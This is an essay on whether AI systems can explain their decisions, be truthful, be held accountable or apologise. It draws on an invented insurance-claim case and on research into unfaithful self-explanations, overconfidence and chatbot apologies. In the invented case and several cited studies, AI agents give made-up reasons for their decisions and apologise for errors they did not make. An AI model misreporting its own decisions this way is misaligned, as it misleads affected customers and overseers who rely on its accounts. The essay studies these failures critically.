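# Explanation, Truthfulness, Accountability and Regret: What AI Systems Lack and Whether the Gaps Will Last

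## What is claimed, and how a model produces an answer

Large language models are computer programs that generate text. Companies and governments use them to answer questions, write letters and, increasingly, prepare or make decisions about people. Critics make four claims about these systems: they cannot explain their decisions, they invent facts with confidence, nobody can hold them accountable, and they cannot regret their errors. Some critics think these gaps are permanent. Many engineers expect better methods to close them, and others think the claims are mostly about people and institutions rather than machines.

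Parts of the complaint are older than today's chatbots. Latsis and a co-author (2020) wrote that a "black box" can cause a decision but cannot explain how it got there, and they worried that organisations would adopt AI partly to shield themselves from blame. The 2026 versions are blunter. In *Rational Opacity*, an essay for the United Nations University, Tshilidzi Marwala describes an AI system refusing someone a loan, a welfare benefit or parole. If no one can explain the refusal, Marwala argues, that person has no meaningful way to appeal. In *AI cannot take responsibility for bad leadership*, the sales consultant Yahnite (2026) tells business owners that AI can write their strategy but cannot answer for its effects on the business.

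The claim about invented facts concerns fabrication (often called hallucination), in which a model presents a false or unsupported statement as fact. *The Lying Machine* (2026), a column about insurers, blames it on a machine that "was never built to know the boundary of what it knows", and argues that bigger models will not fix it. There is evidence for the worry. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *7 ways we're trusting AI too much*, cites a 2025 BBC study in which chatbots altered or made up about one in eight of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles, though those chatbots are now well out of date.

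Critics usually deny that AI systems feel regret by denying that they feel anything. In Mint's *Anthropic's AI constitution might sound advanced but deserves scrutiny*, the chief executive of Microsoft AI writes that AI agents "do not feel, experience or suffer". The Associated Press Stylebook, which many newsrooms follow, gave journalists a similar reminder in September 2026. *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) reported that AI enthusiasts reacted angrily.

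### An invented case

Suppose a pipe bursts in Helen Dunne's kitchen and she claims on her home insurance for the ruined floor. Her policy covers sudden leaks and excludes slow ones. The insurer has handed the claim to an AI agent, which reads the file, decides, and writes to the customer. A separate program that assesses photographs has wrongly labelled her pictures "gradual damage". Because of that label, the agent rejects the claim.

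Dunne asks why. The agent replies that her plumber's report describes corrosion over several months. The report contains no such statement. When she points this out, the agent writes that it is sorry, that it misread the report, and that it will be more careful in future.

This case involves all four claims. The first explanation was false, and the agent gave it as fact. The apology contains a second false explanation, since misreading the report had nothing to do with the rejection. It also contains a promise, and it is unclear what would carry the promise out. The agent has no money or licence to lose if Dunne complains.

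The agent in Dunne's case goes a step beyond what property insurers say they do. *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI* (Schwarcz, 2026), a law professor's essay on claims handling, reports that insurers already use software to estimate damage from photographs, and generative AI to summarise claim files and draft messages to policyholders. Property insurers generally insist that a trained human makes any decision to deny, and describe full automation as a fast track for easy approvals. One company, Lemonade, reported that about 55 percent of its approvals were fully automated by the end of 2025. Schwarcz doubts that the human review of denials is always meaningful, and notes that insurers disclose too little for outsiders to tell.

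Health insurance offers closer parallels. Schwarcz describes a press investigation which found that doctors at the insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 denials that a program had flagged. Plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege that its staff let a predictive algorithm override the judgment of treating physicians. A federal court let the contract claims in that suit go ahead in February 2025, according to KLRD's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), a briefing for Kansas legislators. Neither program is a language model, though, and neither could have made up a reason or apologised.

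In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an article with Ana Jankov on European law, Piernot separates two questions that any such case raises: which organisation bore the legal duty, and whether anyone can reconstruct how the decision was made. The first looks easy for Dunne, since her contract is with the insurer. The second depends on whether someone kept a record of the photo label and thinks to look at it. Asking the agent is a poor substitute for checking that record because of how a model produces text.

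### How a model generates text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₜ, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one:

P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

The software then picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. Engineers call each run a forward pass, and a 300-word letter takes roughly 400 of them. The Lamarr Institute's *Why AI Is Not Sentient* (2026) illustrates one step, with the phrase "Artificial intelligence is" branching into possible next words and their probabilities.

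The model's weights and its context determine those probabilities. Training sets the weights, which are billions of numbers, and ordinary use doesn't change them. The context is all the text that the network receives as input: the insurer's instructions, the claim file, Dunne's messages, and whatever the model has generated so far in the conversation. A new conversation normally starts with a fresh context. Bryson (2025) points out in *Sense of sentience* that some products store notes about a user and feed them into later conversations, but these notes only add text to the context and don't change the weights. The agent's promise to be more careful therefore stays in Dunne's conversation and doesn't affect the next customer, unless the insurer has built something that acts on it.

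Developers first train the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Bryson describes this as learning to predict the average thing to say next in a given context. Developers then train the network further, using human ratings and tasks with checkable answers, to make helpful, polite and correct continuations more likely. In *Built-In Error*, the essayist ephektikoi concludes that a model's confidence reflects how often a pattern appeared in its training text, not whether the pattern was right. That reasonably describes what the first stage rewards, but later training can directly reward being right or admitting ignorance, so experiments are needed to determine whether the conclusion also holds for a finished model.

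Many current models also generate a reasoning trace, or working notes, before the answer. The notes are in the context when the model generates the answer, so they can influence it, though they can also have little to do with it. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. When the model's text calls for an action, such as opening a file or sending a letter, the surrounding software carries it out, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, describe this kind of independence as carrying out operations without a prompt at each step.

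When Dunne asks "why?", her question is added to the context and the model generates a new response. Researchers call this response a post-hoc explanation, which *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) defines as a justification of an answer the model has already produced. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, stresses that this is a separate computation. It starts from a context that already contains the answer, and nothing guarantees that it uses whatever drove the decision. The photo label is still in the file, so the model could draw on it, but it could equally well build a plausible story from the rejection alone.

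Eftekharizadeh tested this by planting a cause for the models' answers. Before each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions, he added a sentence saying that a domain expert favoured a particular wrong option. In three small open models, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, from a baseline near 22 percent. He then asked the models why they had chosen it. Three of the four models he tested credited the expert in 1.8 percent of cases or fewer, and the fourth in 6.4 percent. In some runs, he wrote the wrong answer into the context himself and asked the model why it had chosen it, so the model was giving reasons for a choice it had not made.

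Eftekharizadeh distinguishes two possible reasons why the explanation doesn't mention the expert. The computation that produces the explanation may ignore the planted sentence, or it may use the sentence without naming it. He looked inside the networks to find out which was happening, but the results were inconclusive. The difference matters a great deal to anyone trying to fix the model, but hardly matters to someone in Dunne's position, because she gets the wrong reason either way.

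### Three meanings of "lacks"

People who say that AI lacks explanation, honesty, accountability or regret can mean quite different things, and they often shift from one meaning to another within a single argument.

Sometimes they mean that the behaviour is missing, as when a system gives no reasons or never admits that it does not know. *The Lying Machine* uses this sense when it asks for an insurance AI that tells the customer plainly when it cannot find a coverage in the policy. Researchers call that abstention. Missing behaviour is easy to check for just by reading the output. Today's chat models do not lack explanation or apology in this sense, and Dunne got both on request.

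A more serious charge is that the behaviour is there but has the wrong cause. Mint's *Don't ask AI to explain itself* calls models "masters of confabulation". Confabulation means making up a plausible reason after the fact and sincerely offering it as the real one, though whether a model can be sincere is part of the dispute. Dunne's first explanation fits this pattern because it reads like a reason but did not come from what decided her claim.

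Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, found something similar in larger commercial models. She showed six of them three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked which writer was 17, which 28 and which 45. The teenager had written the most formal answer, so the obvious guess was wrong. DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, had the worst judgment of the six. It got 23 percent of its assignments right, below the 33 percent expected from random guessing, but reported 88 percent confidence on average. When Lee revealed the true ages and asked what had gone wrong, it named its own stereotyping, a fair diagnosis, in 68 of 114 explanations. Lee grants that three short texts on one topic cannot show how common this is, but they do show that a model can describe an error well and be no better at avoiding it. Detecting a wrong cause requires changing the supposed cause to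 see whether the output changes, or comparing what the model says about its judgment with how well it judges, because reading the output is not enough.

In the remaining meaning, the behaviour is present and may even have the right cause, but the speaker lacks the feeling or standing that gives it significance. The head of Microsoft AI argues this in Mint's *Why AI developers should not create systems trained to claim human attributes*, remarking that a computer model of a hurricane will not blow anyone's roof off. On standing, Susienka argues in the journal *Philosophy of AI* that a person whose insurer denies cover for a life-saving treatment deserves a decision-maker who appreciates what is at stake in her particular life. On Susienka's view, she would still be owed something even if Dunne's agent gave her a perfectly accurate explanation.

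Keeping these meanings apart resolves some disagreements. In his 2026 encyclical on AI, Pope Leo XIV wrote that AI systems "do not undergo experiences" and do not bear responsibility for consequences. According to Business Standard's *AI's promise must not come at the cost of human dignity*, Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the audience at the encyclical's presentation that his team had found "evidence of introspection" and internal states that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief. These claims are mostly compatible. Olah was describing internal states and what they do, which bears on whether a model's words have the right cause, while the Pope was denying that AI systems feel anything. Olah also said he did not know what his findings meant.

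### Four ways to judge whether a gap will last

Many critics add that the gaps will never close, and some have quoted a model in support. In Fair Observer's *The Sparring Partner* (2026), a published dialogue with Anthropic's model Claude, Claude's replies include "I carry nothing forward" and describe this as structural rather than temporary. This is weak evidence because the same process produced Dunne's false explanation, and critics who think that models confabulate about themselves cannot consistently rely on a model's account of itself. Four other kinds of evidence are more useful.

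The first is a mathematical proof, which holds only if its assumptions do. *Built-In Error* cites two results. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) found that any model of this general type must produce false output on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) argued that a calibrated model, meaning one whose stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right, must either admit ignorance or guess. The essay takes both to show that no patch can remove the problem, but concedes that results of this kind describe worst cases. That concession is large because the inputs that produce false output could be common or very rare, and a model can avoid guessing by admitting ignorance.

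In Lee's test, excess confidence nearly disappeared between two generations of OpenAI models. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 25 percent of the time with 86 percent average confidence, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from 2026, was right 63 percent of the time with 64 percent confidence. But DeepSeek V4, also a recent model, did no better than GPT-4o. Averages can also make a model look better calibrated than it is. In five of the six models, higher confidence on a particular answer was no sign that the answer was right. A trend across generations is stronger evidence when the same test covers many models and the improvement appears in individual answers.

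If developers train a model specifically to close a gap, and the improvement holds on cases unlike the training cases, the gap was probably an engineering problem. Sometimes training isn't even needed. Adding one sentence about how writers adapt to their audience raised the score of one of Lee's models by 21 points, though it had no detectable effect on the three weakest. But training can also produce the right words directly, without closing the gap. The head of Microsoft AI complains that Anthropic trained Claude on a document that treats its moral status as an open question, and that people then read Claude's statements on the subject as signs of an inner self. Similarly, Brinsa points out in *Confession Is Not a Bug Fix* that a convincing apology cannot establish what failed or whether the correction works. An insurer could train its agent within days to sound more contrite, but checking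 whether the agent rejects the next claim with a wrong photo label would be a better test of the correction.

Finally, a gap may follow from a definition. Medsker and Virmani argue that engineers and moral philosophers use "autonomous" in two unrelated senses. Engineers mean that a system runs without step-by-step direction, while philosophers in the tradition of Kant mean that a being can give itself moral law, which they consider necessary for moral responsibility. Medsker and Virmani call it a category mistake to slide from one sense to the other, like asking whether one number is heavier than another. If they are right, no amount of engineering will make Dunne's agent responsible, and no experiment is needed to show it. Yet they also write that no *current* AI system has the Kantian capacity, a qualifier that would make no sense in a claim about the weight of numbers. It makes their claim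 partly a factual one about today's systems, which could become false as systems change.

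## The case that machines cannot have these capacities

Philosophers who think the gaps are permanent argue that only a certain kind of agent can apologise, obey a norm or decide another person's fate, and that a language model is not that kind of agent, however good its output becomes. They rarely base their case on error rates. If they are right, Dunne's insurer could fix the photo label, the false explanation and the tone of the letter, and its AI agent still would not have apologised to her.

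### What an apology requires

*Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) describes a user who opened a chat with Microsoft's Copilot by saying that an earlier wrong answer had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and wanted to make things right, although it didn't know what the question had been. In a clearer case, from the AI Weirdness post *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, the blogger complained in a new conversation about earlier advice on hiring a giraffe, and ChatGPT apologised for advice it had never given.

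Magnus and colleagues compare such output to the recording that apologises for the delay while a caller waits on hold. They call this a rote apology. At the other extreme is what the philosopher Nick Smith, in a 2008 book, named the categorical apology, the weightiest kind one person can give another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Apology* describes Smith's account as the strictest available. It has twelve features, which fall into four groups:

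- Three concern the record. The apology acknowledges the facts, confronts each harm instead of swapping a large one for a small one, and identifies the moral principles that make the harms wrong.
- Two concern blame. The speaker accepts responsibility, and has the standing to accept it because the wrong was the speaker's own.
- Three concern the victim. The speaker shares the relevant principles with the victim, recognises the victim as a moral agent, and delivers the apology to the victim and not to some third party.
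- Four concern regret and what comes of it. The regret is unconditional, the speaker commits to reform and redress, the intentions are sincere, and the speaker feels fitting emotions such as guilt and sympathy.

Dunne's agent delivered its apology to Dunne, but it failed on the facts, on blame and on reform. Magnus and colleagues expect better chatbots to meet some of the requirements on the list. A future system might reliably name the principle that makes a harm wrong, or signal credibly that it will avoid the same error. They doubt that it could share a commitment to the principle, and they think the emotion is absent, describing Copilot's expressions of sympathy as "just more words".

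Magnus and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot's failure to meet Smith's criteria for apologies proves less than it seems to. Smith meant them as a benchmark, and many human apologies fall short of it. So they look for something that even a modest apology needs and a chatbot lacks.

One candidate argument comes from the philosophy of language, where "I apologise" is a performative utterance. When the right person says it in the right circumstances, it does something, as an umpire's call does. Helmreich similarly argues in *The Apologetic Stance* that redressing a wrong requires someone to perform an act, and that belief or private guilt is not enough. Magnus and colleagues infer that even a chatbot with beliefs might lack the agency and social standing to apologise.

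The premise about standing is sound, but it doesn't clearly rule machines out. Standing like the umpire's comes with a role, and organisations assign roles. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists treat apologies by groups, including companies apologising to customers, as a separate category. They hold that a legitimate representative can apologise for the group without feeling anything, and that the test of sincerity is what follows, such as compensation or a change in practice. An insurer that paid Dunne and corrected its photo program could meet that test even if its agent had drafted the letter of apology. But the apology would be the insurer's, so the example doesn't affect the claim about the agent itself.

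The other candidate is first-person thought. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) retells a well-known case from the philosopher John Perry, in which a shopper follows a trail of sugar round a supermarket, thinking that someone is making a mess. The shopper stops and checks their own cart only on realising "*I* am making a mess". No third-person description, however detailed, has the same effect. An apology needs this kind of thought, because "someone mishandled your claim" is not an apology. Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots produce "I" only because their training text is full of it, and that repeating other people's first-person sentences does not give anyone first-person beliefs.

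The appeal to training is weak on its own, since children also learn the word "I" from other people's speech. A harder problem is saying what a machine's "I" would refer to. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) considers two candidates, the trained model with its weights and the particular computation that generated the sentence. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) adds the service, the character and the session. If the "I" in Dunne's case is the computation that rejected her claim, it had finished before she complained. If it is the model, the same model may be writing to thousands of other customers at that moment. But Perry's case suggests a practical test. The shopper's new belief shows in what the shopper does next, so one could check whether an agent that learns of an error reviews its own earlier work.

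### Pretending that a chatbot has apologised

Magnus and colleagues argue that users could not get the benefits of an apology by pretending that a chatbot had made one. They accept, for the sake of argument, Mallory's (2023) proposal about assertion, which is that a chatbot cannot literally claim anything but users can still learn from its output by pretending that it is a claim.

Their explanation uses a distinction from the philosopher Kendall Walton. When a friend tells you to look up from Orion's belt, you both pretend that some stars form a hunter, which helps you find a patch of real sky. A child who pretends a couch is a fire engine is interested in the fire engine, and the fiction isn't a guide to anything else. Pretending that a chatbot asserts things resembles the Orion case, because the user ends up with a statement about the world that can be checked and used. Pretending that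 it apologises resembles the couch case, because the user gets only an imaginary chatbot with imaginary remorse.

They then concede a point that considerably weakens the argument. If a chatbot apologised more profusely for graver errors, and did not apologise when it had made none, users could learn something from its apologies about how serious the situation was. The pretence would then have a practical use. So make-believe apology fails because today's chatbots apologise indiscriminately, which developers could change. However, a plain error report could carry the same information without tempting anyone to call it remorse.

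### Whether there are beliefs behind the words

Magnus and colleagues also argue that chatbots are the wrong kind of moral agent to apologise. Apology repairs a relationship between parties who recognise each other as accountable and able to change their conduct deliberately. They say that chatbots have neither beliefs nor intentions, and that their exclusion "follows immediately" from this. That premise is much less secure than it was when chatbots were simpler.

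Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, review evidence that models have internal states that work somewhat like beliefs. In one study they cite, Marks and Tegmark found patterns of activity in two models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along those patterns made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false, so the patterns were helping to produce the output. Other researchers found compact internal states that stand for a task, such as finding a word's opposite, and could start or interrupt the task by manipulating them. Williams and Bayne think these states may play part of the role of intentions. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, make a compatible theoretical argument that models meet key conditions in several leading accounts of what it is to represent the world.

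Williams and Bayne classify chatbots as roughly capable of "proto-assertion", which falls short of full assertion. Their example is a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks about the day. The toddler has some of what assertion requires, partially and unsteadily, and it seems arbitrary to insist on a moment at which the whole capacity arrives. Chatbots are in a similar position, with a different mix of strengths. Magnus and colleagues reply that they are "less sanguine" about the evidence, and that a capacity for assertion would not settle whether chatbots can apologize. The second reply is fair, but in making it they give up the quick argument from "no beliefs" to "no moral agency".

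Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, tries to close that route off again. Keshet's argument runs as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Such an agent needs thoughts that are about things for the agent itself, and must be able to take its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
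4. Models built on the transformer, the standard design for language models, have neither capacity.
5. They are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

A thermometer illustrates the second premise. Its display seems to be about the temperature only because people read it that way. If the display shows the wrong number, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it does not hold a mistaken belief about the temperature.

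Keshet argues convincingly that the randomness in how the software picks tokens is not choice, but the support for the fourth premise is weaker. Keshet describes training as the prediction of human text and writes that models sample their own output only after training ends. But developers now add reinforcement learning, in which models generate answers during training and the training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Results like Marks and Tegmark's are also hard to reconcile with the claim that models track only the statistics of words. Keshet could answer that the internal states found in such work still mean nothing *to the model*. But then no experiment on what a state does could count against the premise, and the argument would depend on whether the model has a point of view at all.

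*Against Coercion* (2026) raises a different objection, using a standard that Keshet also invokes, that a responsible agent must be able to act on reasons. It argues that a weak form of this ability is enough for both people and machines, and that current models arguably show some of it already because they track the reasons of the people they serve.

### Whether an optimised system can respond to a norm

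Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, makes the most ambitious argument of the group, because it is meant as a proof and does not rely on claims about consciousness. Sarma distinguishes rules, which cover cases someone has listed in advance, from norms, which apply in situations nobody foresaw. "Do not output X" is a rule, and "do not assert what you lack the evidence for" is a norm.

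Sarma argues that a system can be governed by norms only if it treats some boundaries as absolute, so that no benefit elsewhere can justify crossing them, and can halt when one is threatened. Something outside the system's ordinary reasoning must trigger the halt, because faulty reasoning cannot reliably detect its own faults, and a second reasoner monitoring the first would need a third to monitor it. Sarma's model is pain, which makes a person pull their hand off a hot stove before deliberating.

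Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly, appears to violate both conditions. The method maximises a single number, so accuracy, politeness and safety must all be scored on one scale. If accuracy is worth 100 points, Sarma says, the system will sacrifice it for anything that earns 101 points of user satisfaction. The system also never halts, because a forbidden output is just one with a low score, and the system moves on to the next best. Training a model to refuse only makes the penalty larger, and Sarma takes jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals, as the proof. An external filter controls the system without changing the system itself.

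Sarma adds that the capacity is all or nothing. People exercise it better or worse, but a system either has it or is an instrument. In Sarma's view, a boundary that gives way under enough pressure was only ever a strong preference. Sarma concludes that an AI system can bear no accountability, and that designers, deployers and operators carry all of it. Sarma therefore denies that there is a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which nobody seems fairly to blame.

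The weak step in the proof is its inference from how developers train a model to how the trained model runs. During training, a reward score guides changes to the weights, but in ordinary use the network computes its probabilities without using any reward. Sarma says that the outputs still derive from reward maximisation, which is true of how the network was trained. But an optimiser could design a fuse by trading cost against speed on a single scale, and the finished fuse would cut the current without making any trade-offs. Whether training can produce a similar mechanism inside a network is an empirical question. Jailbreaks are evidence that users can get around the refusals of today's models, but they don't show that this must be true of every trained refusal.

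The arithmetic also assumes that satisfaction can reach 101 points. If the scale stopped at 50, satisfaction could never outweigh accuracy. Sarma would say that accuracy was still only a weight, but it is hard to see what Dunne would lose by that.

The argument may also rule out these capacities in people. Sarma anticipates the objection that humans optimise too, for money or status, and that evolution optimised humans. Sarma replies that evolution selected for reproductive success but produced mechanisms that follow their own internal logic, including some that can override the pursuit of reward. A defender of language models can say almost the same about training. Sarma distinguishes the two cases by claiming that maximisation determines every step a model takes, but that is the claim in dispute.

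The all-or-nothing threshold is hard to apply to humans. A newborn cannot respond to norms and most adults can, so a sharp line implies that each child stops being an instrument on a particular day. Williams and Bayne's gradual account fits children better. Sarma also describes professionals who check AI output under quotas so tight that they merely tick boxes, and writes that they can eventually lose the capacity to halt at all. Elsewhere in the same paper, Sarma says that humans always keep the ability to recover. If the first claim is right, some working adults fall below the line. Yet few people would say that the Cigna doctors who rushed through flagged denials were no longer answerable for them as a result.

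The proof still supports a narrower but useful conclusion, that a deployer should not treat a trained refusal as a guarantee, especially in situations unlike the training cases. Even on Sarma's own terms, the proof applies to only one way of building AI, because Sarma leaves open whether a different design, with a component able to overrule the optimised part, could meet the two conditions.

### A decision-maker who bears the weight

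Susienka's argument applies however an AI system is built. It concerns decisions within relationships that already carry duties, such as a doctor's to a patient or a judge's to a defendant. People in these positions owe the other person what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, the respect due to anyone simply as a human moral agent. For Susienka, this means that someone who grasps the stakes must endorse the decision for this particular person, and reading out a program's conclusion doesn't count as endorsing it.

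This objection holds even when every human expert would have agreed with the program, so greater accuracy and clearer legal liability do not answer it. Susienka thinks that people who delegate such decisions also lose the habit of questioning the law, because a judge who has to sentence the defendant in front of her is pushed to ask whether the law is a good one, and a society that automates sentencing removes that pressure.

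Part of the argument is Susienka's objection that an AI system judges people statistically, by their postcode or by the record of others like them, when each person deserves a judgment about their own case. This is a fair complaint against COMPAS, a program Susienka discusses that scored defendants on their risk of reoffending. It applies less well to an agent that reads one customer's photographs and plumber's report. Human doctors also reason from what usually happens to similar patients.

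Actual human decisions are a greater difficulty for Susienka's standard. The doctors at Cigna were human, but at that speed they can hardly have borne the weight of their decisions. They fail the standard too, which is consistent, but it means that a human signature is not enough to satisfy it. Susienka accepts this and doubts that adding a human reviewer would help much, because reviewers face strong pressure to go along with the machine. A right to a human decision would have to include a human with the time and authority to decide otherwise.

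Susienka also limits the claim. The decisions most likely to need protection are those about liberty, health and relationships, which probably excludes Dunne's kitchen floor. Someone who has suffered biased treatment from human officials might reasonably prefer a machine, and in some places people may face a long delay without an AI decision. The argument establishes a moral objection that has to be weighed against such benefits, but it does not justify a general ban.

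### Which premises a redesign could change

Lack of memory is the premise that engineering could most easily make false. Magnus and colleagues argue that a chatbot which forgets each conversation cannot make plans or sustain a relationship, but they note that better versions already carry information forward. They add that improved behaviour after an apology would not show a change of heart. That is true, but a developer could link the apology to the improvement, so that acknowledging an error starts a correction that later conversations use. The agent would then have a version of Smith's commitment to reform, and the remaining objection would be that it had not had a change of heart.

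Lasting identity is also partly a design choice. An insurer could give one agent a permanent record and make it answerable for a fixed set of customers. Because the same weights can run in many copies at once, someone would have to stipulate what "I" refers to when the agent makes a promise. Such a stipulation can work, as it does for companies, whose obligations continue even after all their staff have changed.

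It is harder to say whether a machine could have a stake in the outcome. Butlin and Viebahn argue in *AI assertion* that a speaker must be open to sanction by those it deals with. Williams and Bayne explain that a speaker is open to sanction only if losing credibility is *bad for* it. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a complaints button that recalibrates itself after enough presses. It responds to criticism, but nothing has gone badly for it. They suggest that to have interests, a system would probably need either to be conscious or to care about something in itself or its surroundings. An engineer might conceivably build a system that cares about something without being conscious, but whether punishing it would make sense is a separate question.

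Felt emotion is different because nobody knows which design change, if any, would produce it, and an eloquent apology would not be evidence that a model had it. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) accordingly urges more caution about attributing consciousness to models than about attributing beliefs and desires. Researchers can look for internal states that influence behaviour as regret would, but finding them would not show that a model feels anything. No engineering result could therefore refute someone who thinks a real apology must come from felt remorse. But that person must explain why an apology from a company or a government, which has no feelings of its own, is ever worth having.

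Engineering cannot give a machine human standing, because no redesign makes it a fellow human being. Susienka adds that even an AI able to bear the weight of a decision would lack the obligations that people have to one another. But *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that standing is something people confer within their shared practices, not a capacity that a system has or lacks. If so, engineers cannot build it, but people could decide to extend it to machines. That might work for the standing to make a promise or accept a complaint. It would not meet Susienka's requirement that the decision-maker share the patient's vulnerability, because no change in custom or law can make a machine fall ill.

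## The case that the gaps are engineering problems

Engineers who expect the gaps to close usually start by asking what an explanation or an apology does for the person who receives it. They divide the capacity to explain or apologize into the parts that produce these effects, then build and measure each part. On this functional view, a machine with all the parts working would have the capacity, whatever kind of thing it was.

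Explanation can be divided fairly easily into separate properties. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) distinguish how convincing a model's self-explanation sounds (plausibility), how well it matches the way the model decides (faithfulness), and whether it helps anyone to act (actionability). They consider today's self-explanations highly plausible but questionably faithful, and they argue that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. Dunne, for instance, might pay for a second plumber's report when only correcting the photo label would help her. The measurements are imperfect. A medical explanation may convince a patient when a doctor would spot the flaw, and removing a comma from a prompt can change a model's answer, which complicates any test that alters the input.

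Researchers can divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and abstention, and score each one. Apology is a harder case for this approach, because so much of it seems to depend on what the speaker feels.

### An agent built to apologise

*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research on machine apologies and lists twelve components of a human apology, including responsibility, explanation, regret, reform and repair. It then derives four capabilities that a machine would need: detecting that something has gone wrong (unless a user reports it), attributing the fault to its own behaviour, explaining the cause, and adapting what it does next.

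Five of the six authors had already built an agent of this kind. In *AI apology* (2023), Harland, Dazeley and colleagues call their method Act-Assess-Apologise. The agent is a simulated household robot, not a language model, and it operates on a small grid that represents a living room. Its job is to collect rubbish and return home. It should also avoid leaving a table out of place or running over the cat's tail. The researchers designed two layouts in which it could not do its job without doing at least one of these.

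They trained the agent by reinforcement learning, with 50 points for finishing, a loss of one point per step, and a loss of 50 for each mishap. During training it learned routes that suited different priorities. The researchers then switched learning off and left only three thresholds adjustable, one per objective. If Uᵢ is the reward the agent expects from an action on objective i, and Tᵢ is the threshold, the objective contributes a capped score:

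sᵢ = min(Uᵢ, Tᵢ)

The agent first compares its possible actions on the capped score for the job. It breaks ties using the capped score for the table, then the one for the cat, and uses the uncapped rewards only if the actions tie on all three. With the cat's threshold at −50, hitting the cat and avoiding it both score −50, so the capped score for the cat doesn't affect the choice. Raising the threshold to 0 gives avoiding the cat a higher score than hitting it.

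Sarma objected that reward-trained systems score everything on one scale. This agent also optimises, but extra reward on a lower-ranked objective cannot make up for a capped shortfall on a higher one. How well an objective is protected therefore depends on its rank, and the objective involving the cat is ranked lowest.

Once deployed, the agent repeats a cycle:

1. **Act.** It takes its next step in the room.
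2. **Assess.** It checks whether the user has become upset. If so, it looks for an objective that has just gone wrong, such as a table that has just moved, and treats that as the cause.
3. **Apologise.** It fills in a template that acknowledges the harm and describes the change it will make, and it adjusts the thresholds to give that objective priority. If the objective already has priority, the agent states that it cannot improve any further.

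The agent's apology and its correction are linked, because the objective it names as the cause is the one it then protects. Dunne's agent produced an explanation and a promise without any such link.

In some cases the method worked very well. In the second layout, the simulated user cared only about the cat. From six of eight starting threshold settings, the agent went from always running over the cat's tail to never doing so, after a single apology in each trial. It began leaving the table out of place instead, which this user didn't mind.

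Other results were less impressive. In the first layout, with a user who cared about the table, the share of runs that left the table in place rose by 70 to 90 percentage points from four of the starting settings, but the share in which the agent finished its job fell by 70 points. The agent had never learned the efficient route that spared the table, so it often protected it by repeating a useless action until time ran out. Harland and colleagues consider giving up the task desirable when the harm is serious enough, but an insurer would not want a claims agent that avoids mistakes by never deciding a claim.

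The agent also sometimes misattributed the simulated user's mood, although it could see the mood fully and nothing outside the simulation affected it. When the user minded only about the cat in the first layout, the agent's apologies were accurate 8 to 29 percent of the time, depending on the starting setting. When the user minded about both mishaps in the second layout, accuracy was 99 percent, but the agent apologised in all 800 runs. It kept running over the cat and correctly apologising for it because it had not learned a route that avoided both mishaps, so measuring only the apologies would have made the agent look successful.

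A larger limitation is that designers must list in advance everything a user might object to. In Sarma's terms, the agent has rules but no norms. It could apologise to Dunne for a wrong photo label only if someone had listed that error. Language models can describe an offence that nobody listed, but nothing connects the description to a change in behaviour. An obvious next step is to combine the two systems. A language model would propose the cause, a second program would check the proposal against the record of the decision, and only a confirmed cause would trigger a correction. The living-room experiment doesn't show that this would work in an insurance company, but none of the steps obviously requires more than engineering.

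### How well people explain themselves

Defenders of the functional view also argue that critics compare machines with an idealised person. The classic evidence that real people fall short of this ideal comes from two studies that the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977. Posing as consumer researchers, they asked passers-by to judge clothing. In one study, 378 people compared four nightgowns, and in the other, 52 people compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People tended to prefer the item furthest to the right, and they chose the right-most stockings almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

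In another study by Nisbett and Wilson, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the rate of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 percent. Asked why they had said Tide, students replied that it was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson also described the experiment to people who had not taken part. These outsiders' guesses about which word pairs would have an effect resembled the students' reports, and neither matched the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people are asked for their reasons, they often infer a plausible cause, as an outsider would.

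They acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the studies could not show that people are never accurate about their own thinking.

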